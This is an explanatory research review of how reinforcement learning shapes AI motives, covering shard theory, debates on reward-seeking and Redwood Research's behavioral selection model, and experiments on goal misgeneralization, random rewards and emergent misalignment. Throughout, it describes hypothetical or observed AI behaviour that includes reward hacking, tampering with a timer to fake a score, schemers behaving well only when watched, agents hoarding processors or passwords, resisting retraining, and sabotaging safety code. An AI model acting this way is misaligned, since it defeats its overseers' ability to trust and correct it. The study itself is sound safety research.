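$$\delta = r - \bar r + V(s') - V(s)$$

With the correct reward and accurate value estimates for the intended cycle, entering the instrumental state gives an error of about +18.4. Staying there gives −1 − 0.19 = −1.19, because the values of the current and next states nearly cancel. Training therefore strengthens entering the state and weakens staying in it. With the faulty reward, staying gives an error of 1 − 0.21 = +0.79, so training strengthens staying too.

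The two cases also differ in what happens if the goal stops producing reward. With the correct reward function, the critic's estimate for the instrumental state falls as training continues, and the agent no longer gets credit for going there. But if the reward function rewards the means, the agent continues to receive that reward, and more training only makes it better at earning it.

Marklund and colleagues mention a method for rewarding progress safely, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The developer gives each situation a score Φ and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from situation *s* to situation *s*′. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that gains 5 points by entering a situation loses them again by leaving, and gets nothing for staying. A developer who gave a coding agent a bonus of 0.1 for securing memory would have to take it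 back by the end of the attempt, so the agent would gain nothing overall from memory it didn't need. But the bonus could speed up learning only in a method that gives credit step by step, not in ordinary GRPO, which uses only the total reward for each attempt.

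## What might reinforcement strengthen: an action, a value tied to a context, or the pursuit of reward?

When a coding agent earns reward for a program that passes its tests, the update makes the commands it issued more likely, but the agent could repeat them for different reasons. It might request extra processors because it has learned to start every job that way, because it has learned to seek computing power when tests run slowly, or because it predicts that the request will raise its score. All three could produce the same commands and earn the same reward in training, so the differences would show only in situations that training had not covered.

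### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people come to have values. In one of their examples, a baby happens to get juice in its mouth. The sugar triggers the brain's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the taste, such as reaching for the pouch. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for it. As the baby learns more about the world, the idea of juice can also trigger this tendency, so the child can look for juice it can't see.

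A *shard* is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement built up and that is active in some contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley center where Turner then worked, gives the example of an adult who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, the person comes to value friendship in similar situations. Pope and Turner think the same process operates in machines. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

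*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes how simple shards could grow into complicated ones. Suppose a baby has learned to grab a red disk in front of its eyes because red disks turned out to be lollipops. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to grab, reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing, and the baby now has a longer routine that it can start in more situations. Udell supposes that the brain assigns credit crudely, perhaps to everything that was active in the last 30 seconds and not before, so many stand-ins for the reward are strengthened at once. Random twitches are strengthened too, but they don't reliably lead to further reward, so they remain minor tics at most.

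Pope and Turner use the word "bidding" for how shards affect a choice. The juice shard favors plans that end in juice, and other shards favor other plans. Neuroscientists describe something similar in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its brain promote different behaviors, such as fleeing or fastening onto a rock, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal through.

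### What an acquisitive shard would do

Applied to the coding agent, shard theory predicts an acquisitive shard only if gaining resources went along with reward, and expects it to be most active in contexts like those where that happened. It would also be one influence among several. Pope and Turner don't specify how the influences combine, but the simplest possibility is that they add up. If *p* is the probability of requesting processors in situation *s*, then

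$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_k a_k(s)\,w_k$$

where *b* is a baseline, *w* is the strength of each shard and *a* is how far the situation activates it, from 0 to 1. Say the baseline is −2, the acquisitive shard has a strength of 5, and a shard for saving the user money has a strength of −4:

| Situation | Acquisitive shard | Thrifty shard | Chance of a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tests | +5 | 0 | 95% |
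| Slow tests, and the user wants low costs | +5 | −4 | 27% |
| A spelling mistake on a help page | +0.5 | 0 | 18% |

Without the acquisitive shard, the chance would be 12 percent in the first and third situations. So the habit barely carries over to the spelling task, and a competing influence can override it even where it is strongest.

There are several ways it could nevertheless come to dominate. One is for training to reward requests across many kinds of task. Let the agent's log-odds of a request in task family *i* be *g* + *s*ᵢ, where *g* is a general tendency and *s*ᵢ is specific to that family. Both start at zero. Each update in a family moves *g* and that family's *s*ᵢ by the same amount, so *g* always equals the sum of the specific terms. If training ends with log-odds of *L*ᵢ in each of *N* families, solving for *g* gives

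$$g = \frac{\sum_i L_i}{N+1}$$

If training on each of ten task families raises the log-odds of a request by the same amount, 10/11 of that increase is general and carries over to a task the agent has never seen. If three of the ten families lower the log-odds by that amount instead, only 4/11 carries over. If five do, nothing carries over, and the agent learns when to make requests without becoming more inclined to make them in general. A real network may not have both general and family-specific tendencies available, or one may be easier to adjust. But the calculation suggests that the tasks on which taking resources lowers reward strongly affect how much carries over.

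A shard can also influence which situations the agent encounters. Udell imagines a student who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a prestigious law school because years there would reward and strengthen it. The student can still refuse because the egotism does not yet outweigh their other values. An agent that chose its own tasks might drift toward ones that need a lot of computing power, and each success there would further strengthen its acquisitive shard. Developers usually choose the training tasks, which limits this drift, but an agent can still commit to a resource-intensive approach early in a long attempt.

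Udell expects sophisticated shards, which can plan, to bypass simple ones that conflict with them. That would tend to weaken a reflex to request processors, unless the requests also served the sophisticated shards. A simple shard might still prevail briefly. Udell's example is a drinker who carefully avoids bars but gives in when a drink is in front of them. Similarly, an agent could show restraint on nearly every task but copy every password in an unlocked file it comes across.

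### Is reward what the trained agent seeks?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained with reward will not generally come to seek reward itself. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Such a coding agent would choose a perfect score from the training program for broken code over a score of zero for working code.

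Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, the brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby," but it strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, its training won't have taught it to act for the sake of button presses. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and neglect the trash.

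Pope added that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. He classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. It would be a planned subgoal, not a habit of acquiring resources.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects all work equally well. Textbook proofs that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward apply only if the agent tries everything. Turner points out that most people never become addicted to cocaine, however rewarding it would be, because they never try it.

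He has narrowed the argument twice. He first claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but withdrew this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. A policy gradient changes whichever weights most effectively make the rewarded actions more likely, whether or not those weights were part of the reasoning the model used. In 2023 he specified that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan using a separate model of the environment. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are examples.

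*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) makes the more modest claim that a trained policy does not necessarily act to maximize reward when it is run. It argues that the researchers who design the training methods are the ones who pursue high reward. It also describes a human captive whom aliens train to predict their text by operating on the captive's brain after each mistake. If the captive can see the answer key, they may copy from it to end the operations sooner, without caring about the score for its own sake.

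### Planners and learners that adapt

Some systems do optimize reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, searches for the moves most likely to win, and winning is its reward. Turner excluded it from his claim in a 2023 qualification.

A harder case for Turner is a model-free method that produces a network which adapts to reward by itself. For example, a network might choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network with no memory, trained while the left lever is rewarded, learns to pull that lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until more training slowly reverses the habit. Suppose instead that ordinary policy-gradient training is applied to a network with a memory of its recent rewards, over many rounds in which the rewarded lever sometimes changes. This network learns to track the reward, switching levers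 after a few failures without further weight updates.

A language-model agent has such a memory, because it can read the results of its earlier commands. This weakens Turner's thesis, but it doesn't make acquisitive habits more likely, because only the network without memory has a habit. The network that adapts would stop requesting processors once the results showed that they weren't helping.

Varied training might also favor seeking reward. Resources help on only some tasks, but thinking about how to score well could help on all of them, so by the earlier calculation reward-seeking would become more general. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022 but replied that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and it could also select just as strongly for a general tendency to follow instructions.

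In 2022 Turner thought that an agent would form other values long before it knew anything about reward, as people do. He has since conceded that a language model has already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. The model may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems chase reward. By December 2025 Turner considered reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022, but he still predicted that standard training would not produce them spontaneously.

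### What reward hacking does and doesn't show

Many developers have seen models *reward hack*, meaning that they score well without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write the expected test answers directly into its program. When people asked Turner whether this proves him wrong, he replied that the term covers two things. In *specification gaming*, the model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated requirements. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes its score. He argued that nearly all known cases are specification gaming.

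The distinction is sound for motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

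It can be hard to tell whether a model has gamed its task or tampered with its reward. One model that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which counts as reward tampering only if the timer is part of the reward function. The distinction helps predict what a model will do with resources, although some of Turner's critics doubt that it matters much, since a deployed model may have no reward signal to tamper with. A model that cheats by habit has no general reason to seize computers, whereas one that cares about its score might take them whenever doing so would raise it.

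### Inherited traits and loose predictions

Critics also question shard theory as an account of people. It traces values to a person's history of reinforcement, but twin studies suggest that genes explain part of the variation in many human traits, including political attitudes. Pope and Turner argue that a genome can't directly hardwire a fear of death, because it can't specify in advance where in the brain the idea of death will form. A defender can add that mathematical ability is also partly heritable, even though there was little evolutionary pressure for it. Genes could influence such traits indirectly, through the learning process and the reward circuits.

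The dispute has limited relevance to AI, because shard theory could be right about AI even if people inherit many of their values. But a language model also starts reinforcement learning with tendencies from pretraining, possibly including a tendency to acquire resources, so the theory would be incomplete if it covered only rewards.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. Shard theorists have no exact definition of a shard and no general procedure for finding one in a network, so someone could explain almost any behavior after the fact by naming a shard for it. The theory does rule some things out, because a shard needs a history of reinforcement and a concept that the network can represent. It would count against the theory if a model developed a strong preference for processors when its requests for them had never coincided with reward during training. Udell himself thought shard theory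 would probably not work out, but noted that its competitors had little support either. He also admitted that the theory doesn't explain why people get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Mallen and Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts these rival views into one framework. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, any computation inside a model that affects the model's actions and can gain or lose influence in training. A cognitive pattern could be a reflex, a shard or a long-term goal.

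They suggest measuring a pattern's influence by removing it from the network and seeing how much the model's behavior changes:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{removed}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

In the earlier example, removing the acquisitive shard lowers the chance of a request from 95 to 12 percent when the tests are slow, an influence of 2.3. On the spelling task, removing it lowers the chance from 18 to 12 percent, an influence of only 0.015. Mallen and Shlegeris offer this measure as an illustration, and it is only as reliable as the method for isolating the pattern.

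The next step is to draw the causes and effects of the pattern's actions. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form:

*actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term results*

How strongly training favors a pattern depends on which actions the pattern leads to and how much those actions increase its influence after training. Often there is no need to trace each action's effects, because training tends to strengthen a pattern that competently pursues something that rises and falls with the pattern's own influence.

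How well a motivation fits training can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent seeks a high number in a log file that records its reward. If it does this by writing better code, the real reward rises too, and training strengthens that behavior. If it learns to edit the log file instead, only the logged number rises, so training doesn't strengthen that behavior.

Three kinds of motivation can fit training equally well in this model:

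- *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, their own influence after training, or something very close to these. A reward-seeker is one example.
- *Schemers* pursue a long-term result, such as power over the future, and behave well in training because they need influence afterward to achieve it.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of many motivations, each for something that helps earn reward in some contexts. Together they can achieve as much reward as the other two. They can include rote habits that aren't directed at any goal.

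Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish two kinds of power-seeking. One is seeking long-term power, which results from having influence after training. The other is gathering resources in a coding environment, which helps to cause the reward. They note that gathering resources would not fit training as well as possible by itself. An agent that only gathered processors would never write any code, so the tendency has to be one of several, including a tendency to program.

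### Why equal reward doesn't mean equal odds

If several motivations earn the same reward, other factors must determine which one a model acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors implicit *priors*, by analogy with the starting probabilities in Bayesian reasoning. Pretraining is the most important of these for current models, which often finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the tricks that would earn more reward.

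Other priors favor different outcomes. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a large collection of special-purpose motivations, which would favor fitness-seekers and schemers. Counting possible goals favors schemers, because nearly any of the many possible long-term goals would make a schemer behave well in training. A prior toward speed favors a patchwork, since a reflex takes less computation than working out what will earn reward. These arguments don't quantify how likely each outcome is.

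An invented example shows how starting probabilities and rewards can combine. Suppose the three kinds are complete policies, with starting probabilities of 90 percent for a patchwork, 8 percent for a reward-seeker and 2 percent for a schemer. With a KL penalty of weight β toward this starting mixture, training settles on a new mixture in which each policy's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(*R*/β), where *R* is its average reward. If all three earn the same reward, the probabilities don't change. If the patchwork earns 0.1 less than each of the others and β is 0.04, the probabilities become about 42 percent for the patchwork, 46 percent for the reward-seeker and 12 percent for the schemer.

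Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a patchwork of motivations might get less reward because a model that meets a new kind of task may know what would score well but have no existing motivation to do it. A reward-seeker would do it at once, so every such task would strengthen the more general motivation, much as language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorizing each text. But if developers keep using the same few kinds of reward function, a patchwork with one motivation for each could get as much reward as anything else. An acquisitive habit is therefore more plausible in a model trained on a narrow range of rewards, where training doesn't push it to replace its special-purpose motivations.

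### One request for processors, three motives

Consider again the agent that requested extra processors throughout its training and earned more reward for it. The three kinds of motivation predict different conduct afterward:

| Situation after training | Patchwork with a request habit | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests run slowly | Requests processors | Requests processors | Requests processors |
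| The task is to correct a spelling mistake | Requests them if the start of a job is the cue | Doesn't bother, unless it expects a better score | Requests them if they serve its aim and nobody will object |
| The agent learns that unused processors now lower its score | May continue until more training weakens the habit | Stops | Stops where graders can see |
| Idle machines are available indefinitely and nobody is watching | Ignores them unless they resemble something from training | Ignores them if they can't affect its score | Takes them if they serve its aim |

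These cases are simplified, and a patchwork might also include a strong motivation to follow instructions, which would stop the requests as soon as a user objected. Still, only the first column contains an acquisitive habit. The reward-seeker and the schemer take resources because of what they expect to gain, so their requests are planned subgoals, even though reinforcement strengthened the motives behind them.

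How much a reward-seeker takes depends on what it counts as one attempt. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that a model that cares only about a short task has little time to benefit from seizing power. If it treats its whole period of use as a single attempt, it could have a reason to stockpile resources. The same essay distinguishes reward-seekers from *influence-seekers*, which will give up reward to keep their influence on what the model does. To tell them apart, developers could honestly offer an agent full control over its own reward in an isolated test. A reward-seeker that believed them would give itself the highest possible score, while an influence-seeker would refuse, since accepting might lead the developers to retrain it. A patchwork would do whatever its training had strengthened in similar situations.

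Redwood Research suspects that rote cheating habits are less dangerous than fitness-seeking, because they involve less ambition and may fail in unfamiliar situations. That seems right for a habit of requesting processors, which would not lead a model to defeat safeguards it had never encountered. The habit could still waste a lot of computing power, or leave saved passwords where someone else could misuse them.

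Researchers at Redwood disagree mainly about which of these kinds of model to expect. A schemer needs an extra step to check whether earning reward still serves its long-term goal. If it always does in training, the check never changes the model's behavior and training may remove it, leaving a fitness-seeker. In March 2026 Anders judged that reinforcement learning favors models that seek reward only within the current attempt, while the tendencies a model has beforehand might favor those that look further ahead. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published that May, describes current models' misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If that trend continues, what models do with resources will depend less on reinforced habits and more on calculation.

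### Beliefs, early accidents and culture

The table also leaves out a fourth explanation, which Mallen and Shlegeris mention in a note. Reinforcement can change what a model believes as well as what it seeks. If an agent earns more reward after it requests processors, it might come to believe that developers want these requests or that every job needs the processors. Clear evidence that the belief is false should stop this agent, but might not stop one acting out of habit. The key-collecting agents in the maze experiments may have been acting on a false belief of this kind.

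The behavioral selection model works least well when the order of events in training matters. For example, an agent that tries a trick early and loses reward may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if training is often like this, their diagram will not predict much, because it treats every attempt as if conditions were the same.

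In May 2026 Mallen added that the original account had neglected reflection, which he thought might turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems seek. A model that noticed itself requesting processors for a spelling correction could conclude that the request was pointless and stop. It could also find a justification and start making such requests deliberately.

He expected culture to matter too, as it does for people, whose motives are shaped heavily by ideas that spread long after their brains evolved. Culture's influence on today's models is limited because they tend to lose coherence over very long stretches of work. But developers can give many copies of a model a shared memory to read and add to. If one copy wrote "reserve extra processors before starting" after a job that went well, the others could adopt the practice without any change to their weights. Retraining the model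 might then fail to remove the behavior, because the instruction would still be in the shared memory.

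## What have experiments shown about what reinforcement strengthens?

The rival accounts of learned motivation predict the same behavior on familiar tasks, so researchers test them by giving a trained agent an unfamiliar task and watching what it does. The earliest clear results came from small networks playing video games.

### Coins and cheese

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun from its usual place to random locations, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while an agent that only made random rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

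In training, going right had always led to a coin, so the reward could not distinguish going right from getting the coin, and the network's built-in biases determined which one it learned. Langosco and colleagues also rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89 percent of the time. They had learned to follow color more than shape, although the reward had not favored either.

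Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun agents' failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go to coins anywhere in the level. But in such training levels, an agent that runs past the coin loses its reward. A few programming tasks on which extra processors are useless would not correct a coding agent in the same way if requesting the processors did not reduce its reward.

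Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of Langosco's agents. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner of the maze. The researchers collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It sometimes chose one and sometimes the other. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, while a statistical model that used only three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the path to it was no shorter.

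The researchers also found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. With activity from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values was often enough to draw the agent toward a spot the researchers had picked, though they couldn't steer it everywhere.

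This is about as close as anyone has come to seeing a shard. Researchers found an influence on the network's choices that was stronger in some contexts than in others, and they could move it. Turner was one of the researchers, but the result doesn't depend on accepting his theory. The main limitation is that the agent was a network of 3.5 million parameters that had not been trained on text. It could not have had a concept of reward, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would pursue reward.

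### Can reinforcement add anything new?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement mostly makes behavior from pretraining more common or adds skills the model didn't have. Much of the argument turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

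Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on only 2 percent of its attempts. Given 128 attempts at a problem, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once. If training raises the success rate to 60 percent on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2 to 30 percent, which makes the model far more useful. But pass@128, the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts, falls from 92 to 50 percent because it can no longer solve half of them.

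Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

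To check whether lucky guesses explained the base models' success at large *k*, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The base model was also fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Teaching a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

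Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) saw the same trade-off in a more controlled study, *EvoLM*. They trained more than 100 models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. With more than four passes through the reinforcement data, pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts) dropped considerably, while correct answers made up a growing share of attempts on problems the model could solve.

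In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from, taking eight attempts at each problem. Yang divided each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong all eight times. The third part, after subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, was never more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five of those successes held up.

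At tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. An unfinished answer gets no reward however good it is, so the first difference between attempts that affects the reward is whether the model finished. In a smaller training run of Yang's own, hesitation words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as common, while accuracy didn't change on problems the model finished both before and after training. Reinforcement had taught that model a way of working, and requesting processors at the start of a job would be another.

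### The replies

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that both sides are right about different problems. They generated arithmetic word problems of known length and pretrained small models on those with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. When they applied GRPO to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 on the longer problems rose by up to 42 percent. Training on problems that were far too hard did not give the same benefit.

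A second experiment varied the share of pretraining data that covered an unfamiliar setting for the problems. Reinforcement carried the model's skill over to that setting when the share was 1 percent, even for problems with 20 operations, but not when it was 0.1 percent or zero.

A model may also learn to solve some new problems even as its pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper's explanation is that models usually see worked solutions to the same questions before reinforcement begins, which leaves little to discover.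 But 32 attempts is a lenient test, since some base models studied by Yue and colleagues overtook their trained versions only with more attempts.

The evidence on combining skills is mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and kinds of expression that were new to them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement produced new combinations if the model already had the component skills. If the model had instead memorized the combined task, reinforcement gave no improvement over what it could already do with 32 attempts.

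*OMEGA* (2025) describes models that often scored above 69 percent on each of two math skills but usually failed problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement took a model from solving chains of two subproblems to solving chains of up to five, but only if the model had already studied some two-part chains. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it had the separate skills.

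Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that the result depends on the starting model, so the question has no general answer. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement can amplify them. Otherwise, the model either has the parts of a solution but can't yet combine them, or lacks parts that it needs to learn first. This seems the most sensible reading of the results so far, though Qu tested it only on artificial tasks with three small models.

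The dispute matters less for simple acquisitive habits than for elaborate ones. Amplification would be enough for requesting processors or saving a password, because each takes one or two commands that a pretrained model can already write. New skills would matter for more elaborate habits, such as using a saved password to open an account, renting machines through it and keeping them running between jobs.

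### Which behavior wins?

If reinforcement amplifies a model's existing behaviors, we also need to know which ones it favors. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on several collections of solved math problems, each in a recognizable style. Two used different styles of code and one used ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded correct answers and tracked which style the models used.

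Within one pass through the training problems, the models settled almost entirely on a single style, usually the most accurate one. One model began by using the first code style for 28 percent of its answers and the second for 62 percent, but it settled on the first. Another model, pretrained on twice as much of the second style, started with a similar mixture but settled on the second, even though its answers in the first had been more accurate. It ended up less accurate than the other model. Neither the starting shares nor the rewards were enough to predict which style a model would settle on.

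The style that reinforcement strengthened also depended on the model's size. A model with 150 million parameters ended up using code, while one with a billion parameters and the same pretraining ended up using prose, which had been its rarest style at the start.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model that had seen only one style, and it picked up a useless habit during reinforcement. Before reinforcement, the model mixed single and double quotation marks in the notes at the top of its programs. Afterward it used one kind consistently. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, and the choice of mark doesn't affect a program's answer, so usefulness can hardly explain the change. The mark may have occurred more often with other features of accurate answers, as Chinese did with correct answers in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, or it may have spread by chance.

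Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied habits that do have a function. They gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of similar size, the same training on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama reached 30 percent. Before this training, Qwen already habitually checked its work and abandoned approaches that failed, while Llama rarely did either.

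The researchers then showed Llama examples of these habits before reinforcement began, and it caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless text left it at roughly 30 to 35 percent. So Llama had lacked these habits, and neither correct solutions nor extra room to write could replace them.

Some of the examples showed four habits together: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Reinforcement strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. But when the examples paired backtracking with only one of the habits that had weakened, that habit survived training. Whether a habit survived therefore depended partly on which other habits it was competing with. Similarly, an agent that requests processors to deal with slow tests might keep doing so unless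 it has a better way to deal with them.

These results fit a collection of separate habits better than a single pursuit of reward. They don't rule out the latter, because a model that pursued reward would also check its work.

### Rewards by coin toss

If a coin toss decides the reward, every action has an expected advantage of zero. Training a language model this way is therefore a cleaner test than Skinner's experiment with pigeons of whether reinforcement strengthens actions that only happened to precede a reward.

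Rulin Shao and colleagues trained language models with random rewards in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, reports that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of math problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping can favor what a model already does most, even with random rewards, because it restrains rare tokens more than common ones. For Qwen, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to have this effect.

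*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another possible explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6 percent of the problems from memory, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards cause the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

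Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun studying more selective data. They collected answers from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on exactly the same answers and rewards:

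| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 points |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 points |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the difference must lie in the model. But the best runs were not typical. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, nearly all of the combined gain of the 16 runs. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

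In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one run out of 32 raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. The instruction prompted the model to behave as if it were doing math, and in one run training happened to strengthen behavior that helped on real problems.

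Accidental credit can change a language model a great deal, but mostly by bringing out something it already tended to do. Correct rewards can counteract accidental changes that affect performance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that correct rewards led a Qwen model to use code less on logic puzzles, while random rewards had no significant effect on the habit. Correct rewards would not counteract a habit of requesting resources if the requests made no difference to the score.

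### How far does a reinforced behavior spread?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its own score in repeated rounds against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it three tests it had not trained on: the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else; a set of choices about how to divide benefits between oneself and another person; and a questionnaire measuring narcissism. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training.

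This is hard to explain as the strengthening of an action, because the Dictator Game has no move called "defect." Something more general must have changed. It could be the model's preference for its own payoff, its belief that these games are about winning, or a selfish character it had absorbed from text in pretraining. All the tests were about how the model treats itself and others, so the change may not extend far beyond such situations. Of the studies on language models, this one still comes closest to testing resource acquisition, since a player who keeps more money in the Dictator Game has more of a resource. But money is the game's only goal, so keeping it doesn't show that a model would gather things it has no use for.

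Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code meant for safety research, even though the training had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

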